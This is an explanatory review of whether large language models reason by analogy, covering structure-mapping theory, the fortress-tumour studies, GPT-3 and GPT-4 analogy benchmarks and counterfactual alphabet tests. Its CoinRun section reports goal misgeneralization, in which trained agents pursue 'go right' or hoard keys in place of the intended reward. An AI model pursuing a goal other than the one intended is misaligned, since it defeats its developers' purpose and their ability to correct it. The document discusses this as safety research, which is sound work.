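# Analogical reasoning in large language models and its use for generating hypotheses

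## Analogies, hypotheses and the goals of trained systems

Analogical reasoning means using a familiar situation to draw conclusions about an unfamiliar one. Scientists have long relied on it, for example when they modeled the atom as a planetary system and a gas as colliding billiard balls. Since the early 2020s, researchers have debated whether large language models also reason by analogy. A large language model is a neural network trained on billions of words of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next word or piece of a word. By repeating this prediction, it can answer questions, write programs and work through problems.

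The argument bears on a practical problem in AI safety. Developers choose what to reward when they train an AI system, but knowing the reward is not enough to know what goal the system has learned, and its behaviour often fits more than one possible goal. Researchers have to think of the possible goals before they can test for them. A language model that reasons well by analogy might help by identifying a resemblance between a puzzling system and something better understood. How far researchers should trust its suggestions depends partly on how analogies work and where people go wrong with them.

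### How an analogy works

The best-known account of analogy is still *Structure-Mapping*, by the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983). Her main example compares the atom to the solar system. The solar system is the source, the familiar case that the analogy draws on, and the atom is the target, the case it helps someone understand.

Gentner divides what a person knows about each case into objects, attributes, relations and higher-order relations. The sun and a planet are objects. An attribute describes a single object, such as the sun being yellow. A relation connects two or more objects, as when the planet revolves around the sun. A higher-order relation connects relations to one another, as when the sun's attraction *causes* the planet to revolve around it. An analogy pairs the objects of the source with those of the target, such as the sun with the nucleus and the planet with the electron.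 It then carries over the relations but not the attributes, so the electron revolves around the nucleus, but the nucleus need not be yellow. The full set of correspondences between parts and relations is the mapping.

Not every relation survives, however. The sun is hotter than a planet and also more massive than a planet, and the two statements have exactly the same form, yet only the one about mass carries over to the atom. Gentner's explanation is the systematicity principle: people prefer to carry over relations that belong to a connected system, and tend to drop isolated ones. In the solar system, physics ties mass, distance, attraction and motion together:

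$$F = \frac{G\,m_s m_p}{R^2} = m_p a_p = m_s a_s$$

Here $F$ is the attraction between sun and planet, $G$ the gravitational constant, $R$ the distance between them, and $m$ and $a$ the mass and acceleration of each. Because the same force acts on both bodies, the lighter one accelerates more, which is why the planet circles the sun. Changing one quantity affects the others. The equation for the atom has the same form, with electric charges in place of the masses in the fraction. Temperature appears in neither equation, so "hotter than" is not connected to these quantities.

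On this account, the quality of an analogy depends on relational similarity, meaning likeness in how the parts of two situations are related, whatever the parts are, rather than on how much the things compared have in common overall. For example, "3 is to 6 as 200 is to 400" is no worse an analogy than "3 is to 6 as 2 is to 4", even though 3 presumably has more in common with 2 than with 200. Surface similarity is likeness in objects, wording or topic, whatever the relations are. A sunflower has only a surface similarity to the sun. Another star with planets resembles the solar system in both ways, and the atom resembles it almost entirely in its relations.

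*Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas, 2025), a review for language researchers, points out that both sorts of likeness come in degrees. It also distinguishes near analogies, within one subject area, from far analogies, between dissimilar ones. People generally solve near analogies more easily, but far analogies do more to prompt new solutions to problems.

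### From recalling a source to checking an inference

Psychologists divide the work of analogy in different ways. Novick and Holyoak (1991) name retrieval, mapping and learning as the usual three processes, while Petersen and colleagues list five. For someone who wants hypotheses, four steps matter:

1. Recall of a source, which means finding a useful source in memory without being shown it. A person thinking about atoms might come up with the solar system, or with a satellite circling the Earth.
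2. Mapping the source onto the target, so that each part has its counterpart.
3. Drawing an inference. As Gentner (2025) describes it, people project onto the target whatever belongs to the shared system but is still missing there. If the sun's pull causes the planets to orbit, perhaps the nucleus's pull does the same to electrons.
4. Checking the inference against what is known or can be measured. Electrons do not follow elliptical orbits as planets do, so a physicist who carried that detail over would be wrong.

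In practice people often combine these steps, but checking needs evidence that the others do not provide. Gentner's mapping rules depend only on the form of the knowledge, not its content, so a tidy mapping can produce a false conclusion as easily as a true one.

### The fortress and the tumour

A reasoner can also succeed at one of recall and mapping but fail at the other, and the classic evidence comes from a medical puzzle. In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) asked students how a doctor could use rays to destroy a patient's inoperable stomach tumour without destroying healthy tissue. High-intensity rays would destroy both the tumour and the healthy tissue in their path, while low-intensity rays would harm neither. One good answer is to aim several low-intensity rays from different directions so that their intensities add up at the tumour. Four decades later, Webb,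 Holyoak and Lu (2023) gave the puzzle to the language model GPT-3 in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*.

Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to it, but all are mined so that small groups can pass and a large force would set off the explosives. The general splits his army into small groups, sends each down a different road, and has them arrive together. The fortress corresponds to the tumour, the general to the doctor, and the small groups to the weak rays. The fit is imperfect because the mines would destroy the army and nearby villages, whereas the strong rays would do the destroying themselves. The mismatch disappears when the problem is described slightly more abstractly, as "the full force cannot go by one route".

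Hardly anyone thinks of converging rays unaided. In one experiment, four of 50 students (8%) did so without a story, compared with 76% of those who had the fortress story in front of them and a hint that it might help. In another, students memorised the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, supposedly for a memory test, and then tried to solve the tumour problem without the text. Of the 12 who were told that one of the stories might help, 11 found the solution. Of the 15 who were given no hint, three did, and Gick and Holyoak suspect that only one of those three had noticed the analogy. Both groups remembered the story about equally well. When students memorised only the fortress story, 43% solved the problem before any hint and 76% had solved it by the end.

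The samples were small, and Gick and Holyoak warned against generalising from a single target problem. Later work still describes the same overall pattern. Pedone et al. (2001), summarising this study and a 1983 sequel, report that about 10% of participants solved the problem without a story, about 30% solved it with the story but no prompting, and roughly another 50% solved it after a hint.

Most of the students who failed without a hint evidently had the source in memory and could map it once somebody pointed to it, but they did not recall it on their own. Recall and mapping are therefore different skills, and a test that supplies both situations measures only mapping. Recall fails partly because surface similarity strongly influences what people remember, so a tumour reminds them of other illnesses more readily than of sieges. The same people nevertheless prefer relational similarity when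 they judge an analogy.

Gick and Holyoak also found that students given a useful analogy proposed fewer other solutions. Students with the fortress story offered an average of 1.17 solutions besides converging rays, compared with 2.12 for students without a story. Only 2% of those with the story suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 28% of those without one. A misleading story led many students to a solution that the problem rules out. When the general in the story dug a tunnel under the mines, eight of ten students proposed operating on the patient to clear a path for the rays, compared with 43% under other conditions. The instructions invited students to mention even ideas they would reject, so some of them surely knew that an operation was ruled out. Still, these results give reason to worry that a reasoner that stops at one attractive analogy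 will miss other hypotheses.

### The goals of the CoinRun agent

A goal hypothesis is a proposal about what a trained system is pursuing. The usual example is an early game-playing agent, far simpler than today's language models, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it collects more reward. The game, CoinRun, has computer-generated levels in which the agent starts at the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin earns 10 points, and nothing else earns any.

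In every training level the coin lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" fitted the agent's behaviour equally well. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent's skills carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not.

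Success rates alone can hide the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent with the same kind of training picked up the coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline that moved and jumped rightwards at random. More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins, and in the replication by *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

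Besides "get the coin" and "go right", another possible goal was "reach the wall". The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have been heading there. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Oddly, the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values to positions at the wall, so the agent's estimates and its movements pointed to different goals. The experiment was easy to run once someone had thought of the wall as a possible goal.

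Analogy is one way to generate such hypotheses. Langosco and colleagues use an analogy with evolution that safety researchers had been discussing since at least 2016. Evolution selects for the number of descendants, yet the humans it produced care more about things like food and love. If training corresponds to evolution, reward to reproductive success, and the trained agent to humans, then the agent may pursue something that is simpler and more frequent than the reward and that occurred alongside it during training. Another of their agents behaved this way. It earned reward by opening chests, which required keys, and it trained where keys were scarce. When given twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for. The analogy suggests a hypothesis to test but does not establish that any particular agent will behave like this.

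### Hypotheses nobody has thought of

Langosco and colleagues also give a formula for weighing possible goals against an agent's behaviour, but any such calculation has to start from a set of candidates, which may not include the right goal. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford has argued that science as a whole is regularly in this position. He calls a hypothesis an "unconceived alternative" if the available evidence supports it well but nobody has yet thought of it.

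In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Stanford argues from the history of theories of motion, from Aristotle through Descartes and Newton to the present. The evidence available when each earlier theory was accepted also strongly supported the later ones, but scientists of the time had not thought of them. Stanford reasons that if this has happened in virtually every field, it is probably happening now. In *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, he draws the same lesson from Darwin's account of heredity.

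Many philosophers resist the conclusion. Philip Kitcher asks for an actual rival before giving up confidence in a theory. Ruhmkorff (2011), in *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives*, examines the objection that individual scientists may fail to think of an alternative even when the scientific community as a whole does not, and he finds two replies to it inadequate. The objection seems weaker for trained systems, because the group examining a particular AI system may be small and in a hurry, while a scientific community can spend generations on one question. But Kitcher's demand suits trained systems well, since an investigator can use a hypothesis about a system's goals only once somebody has stated it.

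John Stuart Mill had already connected the problem with analogy. He wrote that besides the hypotheses people consider, there are probably a thousand others that they cannot conceive "for want of anything analogous in our experience". If he was right, a reasoner with more sources for analogies should be able to conceive more hypotheses, and a language model is trained on far more text than any person could read.

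Whether that advantage is real depends on two disputes. The first is whether language models reason by relations at all. Webb and colleagues found that GPT-3 matched or beat college students on most of their analogy problems, and concluded that the model had acquired a general ability to solve them. Sceptics suspect that it relied on patterns from its training data, in which case it should do worse on unfamiliar problems.

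The other dispute is whether a model's analogies can suggest goals that nobody has listed. A model might map perfectly between two situations it is given, yet be as poor at recalling a source as the students who got no hint. It might also recall only the comparisons that safety researchers already use, especially evolution. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly, so any answer has to be inferred from experiments on related questions.

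## The case that language models reason by analogy

The dispute over whether language models reason by relations took shape in 2023, when Webb and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with people on four kinds of analogy problem. The version they tested was released at about the same time as ChatGPT and was several generations old by late 2026, so its scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Both sides still start from the argument that Webb and colleagues drew from those scores.

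Psychologists use analogy problems to measure how well people solve unfamiliar problems. Earlier neural networks had solved analogy problems, but often after training on very large sets of them, sometimes millions, so they may have learned only one kind of puzzle. Webb and colleagues therefore tested GPT-3 zero-shot, without training it on the task or showing it worked examples. If it did as well as people, that would suggest it had picked up a general ability to find and apply relations while learning to predict text.

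### Digit matrices

The most important of the four tests was a new one, modelled on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known intelligence test made of geometric shapes. A digit matrix is a three-by-three grid with the last cell blank, and the solver has to work out the rule and fill the gap. Here the digits rise by two along each row, so the answer is 9:

$$\begin{matrix} 3 & 5 & 7 \\ 1 & 3 & 5 \\ 5 & 7 & ? \end{matrix}$$

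Harder problems have several digits in each cell, with a separate rule for each position. Others use logical rules. In one, the middle cell of every row contains all the digits in the cells on either side.

Forty undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) took the test. The students and GPT-3 each produced an answer and also chose one from eight options. Webb and colleagues report that GPT-3's odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 1.88 times the students' when it produced its own answer and 6.27 times theirs when it chose from the list. On a problem where a student had a 50% chance of being right, GPT-3 would be right about 65% of the time when producing an answer and 86% when choosing one. These figures describe the average student, but some students beat GPT-3, and the best of them answered every problem correctly.

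GPT-3 also tended to do poorly on the same problems as the students. Both did worse when digits rose or fell than when they stayed the same or changed places, and worse as the number of different rules grew. Across 32 types of problem, the correlation between their scores was 0.39 (0 would mean no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). In a further experiment, Webb and colleagues gave GPT-3 and 47 other students the problems in order of difficulty. Both then did almost as well on five-rule problems as on simpler ones, but made more mistakes on one simple rule, probably because they confused it with a similar rule they had just used.

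### Letter strings

A letter-string analogy is a puzzle such as "a b c d becomes a b c e, so what does i j k l become?" Most people answer "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The puzzles get harder when the target looks less like the source. If the target is "i i j j k k l l", changing only the last letter gives "i i j j k k l m", while treating each pair as a unit gives "i i j j k k m m". Other complications include reversing the target or putting an x between its letters. Webb and colleagues wrote a new set of these puzzles with up to three complications each.

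GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times those of 57 UCLA undergraduates. Most of its lead came from the easiest puzzles, which had no complications. GPT-3 and the students both did worse with each added complication, and their scores across 41 types of puzzle had a correlation of 0.7, much higher than on the digit matrices.

Webb and colleagues treat such matches as signs that GPT-3 was solving the problems in roughly the way people do. The matches are weaker evidence of this than they appear, because a puzzle with three complications is harder than one with none for almost any method. A solver that worked quite differently from a person might still show much the same pattern. Also, only 41 of the 252 possible puzzle types had enough answers to compare.

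GPT-3 also generally did well on puzzles that applied a letter pattern to words, which is harder to explain by familiarity with the alphabet. For example, if "a b c" became "a b d", then "cold cool warm" should become "cold cool hot". Webb and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 had an abstract notion of "the next one along" that applied to temperatures as well as letters. They began each puzzle with "Let's try to complete the pattern:", and GPT-3's scores fell when they left this out or wrote the puzzle as an ordinary sentence, but the scores stayed within the students' range.

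### Word pairs and stories

Problems with digits and letters involve only a few artificial relations, so Webb and colleagues also used verbal analogies, such as "love is to hate as rich is to ...", with a choice of "poor" or "wealthy". They gathered four existing sets, which they believed were all those with published human results, and counted the option GPT-3 rated most probable as its answer. On a UCLA test, GPT-3 did at least as well as 57 people recruited online, and on a set from 1980 it did at least as well as 20 Yale undergraduates. On 374 questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, it beat the estimated average for high-school students. On the last set, it scored slightly below 241 undergraduates, and both GPT-3 and the undergraduates did worse when the two pairs of words were far apart in meaning.

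The verbal test may be the easiest of the four for a language model to pass without reasoning. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, re-examined the other three tests but left this one out. They argue that analogies between single words are easy for language models, probably because of how they represent words.

In the more demanding story test, the solver reads a source story and then picks the better analogy from two other stories. Both contain similar events, but only one links them by the same causes. In one source story, a hunter with featherless arrows shoots at a hawk and misses. The hawk realises that he wants feathers and gives him some, and the grateful hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. In the far version, the hawk becomes a small country that makes very clever computers, and the hunter becomes its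 warlike neighbour. In the correct story, the neighbour attacks and fails, then the country offers to sell it computers and receives a promise of peace. In the incorrect story, the country sells the neighbour a computer first, to secure the promise, and the neighbour attacks anyway. Both stories involve computers, missiles and a promise, so the solver can't choose between them on those details alone.

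This was the one test on which students clearly beat GPT-3. Of the 54 students, 15 chose correctly every time. *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models* (2025) reports overall scores of 67% for GPT-3 and 85% for the students. The odds of a correct answer were therefore about 2 to 1 for GPT-3 and nearly 6 to 1 for the students, in line with the odds ratio of 0.37 that Webb and colleagues report. GPT-3 did better than chance on near analogies, where the correct story also had a bird and a hunter. On far analogies, its small lead over chance could have been luck.

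In a first trial, Webb and colleagues found less of this weakness in GPT-4, the next major model, which chose almost perfectly on near analogies and better than chance on far ones. They expected larger models to become more sensitive to causes.

### Using an analogy to solve a problem

All four tests gave the solver both halves of the analogy. To test whether GPT-3 could use an analogy to solve a problem, Webb and colleagues used Gick and Holyoak's tumour problem. Given the problem alone, GPT-3 suggested placing a radioactive source inside the tumour. This is a real treatment, called brachytherapy, but the intended solution is to aim weak rays at the tumour along several paths. GPT-3 proposed that solution after it was given the fortress story. When asked, it also correctly matched the parts of the two cases.

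Next they placed the fortress story between two irrelevant ones, about wine merchants and about twins who cheat in a race. GPT-3 again proposed brachytherapy. When they added a hint that an earlier story might help, it identified the fortress story and proposed the converging rays. Gick and Holyoak's students had shown the same pattern. But the fortress story was still in GPT-3's prompt, so without the hint it had failed at an easier task than recalling a source from memory.

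These were single answers, so they cannot be compared with the students' success rates. GPT-3's training data may also have included the puzzle. The model could name the journal and year of the 1980 study, although Webb and colleagues found no sign that it had memorised the analogy. If it had stored the textbook solution, it would probably have proposed converging rays when given the problem alone. It also solved the problem when given lesser-known stories in which a researcher mends a lightbulb with several weak lasers or ultrasound beams. However, those stories revealed much of the solution, and GPT-3's answers repeat much of their wording, replacing beams and glass with rays and tissue.

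GPT-3 did much worse on a physical problem that psychologists designed for children. The solver sits at a table and must move gumballs from a nearby bowl to one out of reach, using things like a walking cane, a cardboard tube and string. Some children first heard a story about a genie who used his magic staff to pull a distant bottle closer. These children most often used the cane to pull the far bowl closer. GPT-3 proposed elaborate arrangements of tube, tape and string that would not have moved any gumballs.

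Webb and colleagues blame GPT-3's poor grasp of physical objects rather than its mapping, because it could explain how the story and the problem corresponded when asked. In their supplement, however, GPT-3 described the general likeness after the story about the staff but did not match the staff with the cane, which the solution requires. Its mapping seems to have been incomplete as well.

GPT-3 also could not recall a source from past experience, because it had no memory of particular episodes to search. It used the fortress story only while the story was in its context, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at one time. Once the story was gone, GPT-3 again proposed brachytherapy. Webb and colleagues state that their tests did not cover this kind of recall.

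### The argument from new materials

The digit matrices are the best evidence against the obvious objection to all these results, which is that the answers might have been in GPT-3's training text. The original training text ran to over 400 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and nobody outside OpenAI could search it. But Webb and colleagues invented both the problems and the format for the study, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers and is very unlikely to have been trained on anything similar. It still outscored the students, so it must have worked out the answers from the grid.

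The argument is weaker for the other tests. The letter strings were also new, but websites discuss similar puzzles. Most of the verbal analogies and all of the stories were in a publicly downloadable file. Webb and colleagues asked GPT-3 to describe letter-string puzzles and to complete the word analogies and stories from their openings, and found no evidence that it had learned them in training. These prompts could have failed to reveal material it had learned, so the case depends mainly on the matrices.

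New problems rule out only memorised answers, because a problem can be new as a whole and still consist of familiar parts, such as counting up in twos or repeating a set of items in a different order. A comparison of several versions of GPT-3 suggests that familiarity with the parts made a difference. A version with extra training on computer code did well on digit matrices and letter strings but scored close to chance on verbal analogies. The original version, which OpenAI had trained only on web text, did fairly well on the verbal analogies. Webb and colleagues think the code training probably helped with the matrices and letter strings, because code also arranges simple characters in very regular ways.

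New problems can also share a layout that makes them easier for a language model. In the original matrices the blank was always the last cell, so GPT-3 only had to continue a sequence, as it had been trained to do. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the blank to a random cell, people did as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. Replacing the digits with other symbols made little difference to either people or models. So the models depended on the position of the blank, which should not have affected a reasoner who had understood the rule. Lewis and Mitchell raise a similar doubt about letter strings, because the models also did worse with shuffled alphabets. Defenders reply that a newer model can solve such puzzles if it can write and run code.

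Part of the disagreement is about what counts as reasoning. People also learn patterns in one activity and use them in another, and this is still considered reasoning. Webb and colleagues point out that human writing is full of analogies, so a system that learns to predict it well probably has to learn something about how analogies work. They do not claim that GPT-3 acquired its ability as a person would. They call the result "fundamentally parasitic on natural human intelligence" and see no reason to expect that such a system would have begun to think in analogies without human text.

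Webb and colleagues also suggested why a network like GPT-3 might be suited to reasoning by analogy. GPT-3 is a transformer, which repeatedly compares every part of its input with other parts to see how similar they are, and psychologists' computer models of analogy rely on the same sort of comparison. This explanation was a conjecture, since they had studied only GPT-3's answers, and they accepted that it might solve the problems quite differently from a person.

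### A replication with an open model

Only OpenAI could inspect or alter GPT-3, so it mattered whether the results would hold for a model that anyone could download. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) tested one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models: A Replication with Open-weights Alternatives*. They used the original digit matrices and letter strings, and a larger collection of stories, which gave the story test more statistical power. They did not repeat the verbal analogies.

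With Mixtral, the effects on digit matrices and stories were in the same direction and again statistically significant, but the model did not beat the human participants on letter strings. The digit-matrix result matters more to the argument because it shows that success on the study's newest material was not limited to one company's model.

There was another reason to doubt that models beat people on letter strings. Lewis and Mitchell obtained nearly the same scores from GPT-3 as the original study, but the people they recruited online did better than the original study's UCLA students on the simplest puzzles, where GPT-3 had gained most of its lead. They suggest that the difference may be due to the procedure or to who took part. Whether GPT-3 was better than people at these puzzles therefore depends partly on which people took the test, though its ability to solve many of them is not in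 dispute.

### Word analogies from newer models

More recent evidence comes from a study first posted in March 2026. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, had models complete word analogies in their own words, with no options to choose from. They were testing a theory from 1973 in which every word is a point in space and a relation is the step from one point to another. To complete "A is to B as C is to ...", the solver takes the step from A to B and starts it from C instead:

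$$D \approx B - A + C$$

The four points then form a parallelogram. In a toy example, each word has just two coordinates, the first for royalty and the second for maleness. "Man" is (0, 1), "king" is (1, 1) and "woman" is (0, 0). To complete "man is to king as woman is to ...", one subtracts "man" from "king" and adds "woman". The result is (1, 0), which is royal and not male, and the nearest word is "queen". Real systems learn several hundred coordinates for each word from the words that appear near it in a large body of text, so the coordinates don't have such clear meanings.

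The arithmetic works less well than this example implies. The calculated point often lies closest to one of the three words already in the question, so programs find "queen" only because they exclude those words. In 2020, Peterson and colleagues found that a cruder rule, which ignores the relation and picks a word similar to C, predicted the full range of people's answers better than the arithmetic did. Liu and colleagues wondered whether the theory was wrong or people were not very good at producing analogies.

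Six models completed 846 analogies that people had already completed for the 2020 study. Then 390 people rated how well the answers preserved the relation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the six models received significantly higher average ratings than people did, though the largest difference, for GPT-5-mini, was only 0.18 points. Because the raters judged how alike the two relations were, the result bears on relational similarity and not just on whether the words sounded right together. Answers that came closer to completing the parallelogram also earned higher ratings, whereas answers more similar to C did not.

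The models also gave good answers that no person had given. Liu and colleagues had ratings for 1,869 such answers, and 217, or about 12%, scored higher than the best human answer to the same question. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ...", the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62, while the model answer "shock" scored 6.38. Only eight to ten people rated each analogy, so chance probably accounts for some of the 217. Even so, this is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a model found an analogy people had missed.

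Liu and colleagues also argue that the models were unlikely to be copying from their training data, because no human participant had given most of the models' distinct answers. That argument is weaker, since an answer that no participant gave may still be common on the web.

The models led largely because people gave many weak and unusual answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common human answer with the most common model answer, the models' overall advantage disappeared. The models' answers also varied much less. Their 203,040 responses included only 5,943 distinct answers, while people's 26,265 responses included 9,136. This was partly due to settings that kept several of the models from choosing improbable words. The lack of variety is still a drawback for someone collecting hypotheses, because one good idea among many poor ones may be more useful than many sound but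 similar suggestions.

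## The case that models depend on familiar patterns, and the replies

Critics of the 2023 results proposed testing models on versions of a task that keep the rule but replace the familiar material, for example with a shuffled alphabet. A solver that works out the relation in a puzzle and applies it should do about as well on these versions, while one that relies on patterns from its training text should do worse as the material becomes less familiar. Such versions are called counterfactual variants, a term from a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, who used them to test language models' reasoning. People usually take the same test for comparison. If they also do worse on the variant, it is probably just harder, and a model's lower score is little evidence that it relies on familiar patterns.

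The test matters for anyone who uses a model to generate hypotheses. Martha Lewis, one of the critics, argues in an article from the Santa Fe Institute that everyday use will keep putting models in situations unlike their training data. Forming hypotheses about an AI system with an unknown goal may well be such a situation.

### A puzzle in a shuffled alphabet

A typical variant begins by giving the solver a new alphabet:

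- first half: x y l k w b f z t n j r q
- second half: a h v g m u o p d i c s e

Consider an alphabet reordered so that n follows t and s follows c. If "b f z t" becomes "b f z n", then "p d i c" becomes "p d i s", because the first three letters stay the same and the last is replaced by the letter that follows it. The same rule turns "a b c d" into "a b c e" in the ordinary alphabet.

A solver that relied on the ordinary alphabet might write "p d i d", because d normally follows c. One that copied the change literally would put n at the end and write "p d i n". The second answer follows a rule that fits the source, so it is wrong only by convention. In 2023, Webb and colleagues used their own intuition to decide which answers to count as correct, and their critics adopted the same standard so that the scores could be compared.

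Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, used this alphabet to test GPT-3 and 121 undergraduates at the University of Washington. They kept the six rules from the original letter strings:

- add the next letter
- replace the last letter with a later one
- replace the first letter with an earlier one
- delete a repeated letter
- correct a letter that breaks the sequence
- sort the letters into order

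They also widened the spacing from one letter to two, so that "a b c d" became "a b c f" and GPT-3 could not succeed by reciting the alphabet.

The students did about as well on the altered puzzles as on the originals. When both changes were made at once, GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six rules. It stayed near its original level on the other two, deleting a repeated letter and sorting. Those two use only letters already in the string, whereas the other four require a new letter from the unfamiliar alphabet.

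Hodel and West also tried the new alphabet with the ordinary spacing, to check that GPT-3 could handle it at all. GPT-3 kept at least 30% of its original accuracy on every rule but one, which they counted as a pass. This standard is lenient, since a model could lose 70% of its accuracy and still pass.

Hodel and West also objected to the claim that GPT-3 solved letter-string puzzles zero-shot. ChatGPT could produce examples of these puzzles on request, which suggests that it had seen some in training, although they call this evidence circumstantial because ChatGPT had more training data than GPT-3. They offered another explanation for why GPT-3 and students found the same puzzles hard. If people struggle with complicated puzzles, the web may contain fewer solutions for a model to learn from.

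### More alphabets, and a check on understanding

A single shuffled alphabet might have been unusually difficult, so Lewis and Mitchell used many. They moved two, five, ten or twenty letters, with seven alphabets for each number, and made further alphabets from symbols that are not letters. They gave the puzzles to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to 263 people recruited online.

On the simplest puzzles, which had no complications, people averaged 75.4% across all the alphabets, compared with 48.8% for GPT-3, 45.2% for GPT-4 and 35.0% for GPT-3.5. People did nearly as well with the strange alphabets as with the ordinary one. The models did worse when letters had been moved and worse still with symbols, though their results for symbols come from only 40 of these puzzles.

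The contrast is weaker on harder puzzles. With one complication, such as a target in reverse order, people's average score fell to 35.8% and GPT-4's to 27.1%. People also did much worse on these puzzles when the alphabet was made of symbols. So people were also limited in how well they could apply a relation to unfamiliar material, and the critics' case rests mainly on the easiest puzzles.

A model might fail only because it did not understand that it should use a made-up alphabet. To check, Lewis and Mitchell showed the models each alphabet and asked which letter came before or after a given letter. GPT-4 was almost always right, even about symbols and letters that the shuffling had moved. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time when the question involved a moved letter. GPT-3.5 had more trouble with previous letters. An earlier and shorter study, *Using Counterfactual Tasks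 to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024), reports that in alphabets with two letters moved, it got only 49% of the previous-letter questions involving those letters right. Misunderstanding may therefore explain some of the older models' errors, but not GPT-4's, since GPT-4 could read the new order and still failed more than half of the puzzles.

The earlier study also compared samples of wrong answers. About 39% of people's errors followed another rule that fitted the source, such as always ending with the same letter, compared with 22% of GPT-4's errors and 6% of GPT-3's. The models' errors were more often hard to connect with any rule.

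### Moved blanks and reordered stories

Lewis and Mitchell's other, less well-known tests matter for the replies because they do not involve an alphabet. In the digit matrices, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 47.7% when the blank moved, and GPT-3.5's fell by about as much. People scored 71.5% on the original layout and 77.1% on the new one. GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions of a simple grid, so it had not misread the layout.

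GPT-4 still scored 79.2% when symbols replaced the digits, but these matrices left out the puzzles in which digits rise or fall, because the symbols had no natural order. Unfamiliar characters had little effect on the models' performance when the rule was only about which characters matched or changed places. The models did worse when they had to use an unfamiliar order.

Lewis and Mitchell tested GPT-4 on the 18 far story analogies from the 2023 study. It chose correctly for all 18 when the right answer came first, but for only 13 when it came second. The original data had the same bias, with 16 correct in one order and 11 in the other. People scored 78% in either order. The order should not affect a solver that compares causes in the two stories, so anyone who asks such a model to choose between two analogies should ask twice, with the order reversed.

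The stories also contained a possible shortcut. In one source story, a mule called Julius sees some pears, suspects they are rotten and wants to find out, but cannot reach them. In the correct match, a girl called Cindy thinks some records look bad and wants to buy them to see if she is right, but cannot afford them. In the incorrect match, Cindy wants the records, finds them too expensive, and only then decides that they are probably boring. The correct story follows the source almost sentence by sentence, so a solver could pick it by matching sentences without comparing causes.

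Lewis and Mitchell rewrote the correct stories to remove this likeness. GPT-4's score fell from 86% (31 of 36) to 72% (26 of 36), and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Lewis and Mitchell warn that 18 stories are too few to show whether the rewriting lowered GPT-4's score more than people's. GPT-4 still did about as well as people overall, so the order effect is stronger evidence of a weakness.

### Children and secret codes

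Hodel and West had pointed out that adults would beat children on these puzzles, yet nobody would conclude from this that children cannot reason about new problems. It matters more whether a solver's score holds up when the material changes. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models. Each attempted five short puzzles in the Latin alphabet, five in the Greek alphabet and five in a list of keyboard symbols. The researchers told the children that the Greek letters and symbols were a secret code.

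| Share correct | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o easily outperformed the children on puzzles in the familiar alphabet but did worse than they did when the puzzles used symbols, so being good at a kind of puzzle is evidently different from being able to transfer that skill. All four models also sometimes made an error that people never made, copying the change literally in 5% to 21% of their answers.

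Stevenson and colleagues then tested each rule on its own. The models could easily repeat a symbol, which requires no knowledge of the order, but had much more trouble finding the previous symbol or the one two places ahead. Claude 3.5 could usually name these when asked directly, in all three alphabets, but still did worse on the analogies as the alphabet became less familiar. Stevenson and colleagues suspect that the models could not build a usable representation of a new alphabet on the spot, even when given the list.

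The test was small, with only fifteen puzzles, and the children all came from one Dutch school. The models were also given slightly different material from the people, with the Greek letters spelled out as words, such as "alpha", and one extra worked example. Their replies were limited to ten tokens, which left almost no room to work through a puzzle before answering. This matters when comparing their scores with those of newer models, which usually write out their reasoning first.

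### The reply: GPT-4 could not count

In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) agree that GPT-4 failed with shuffled alphabets, but attribute the failure to difficulty with counting. They argue that a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, and that language models are known to be bad at counting the items in a list. GPT-4 might therefore have understood the analogy but got the positions wrong.

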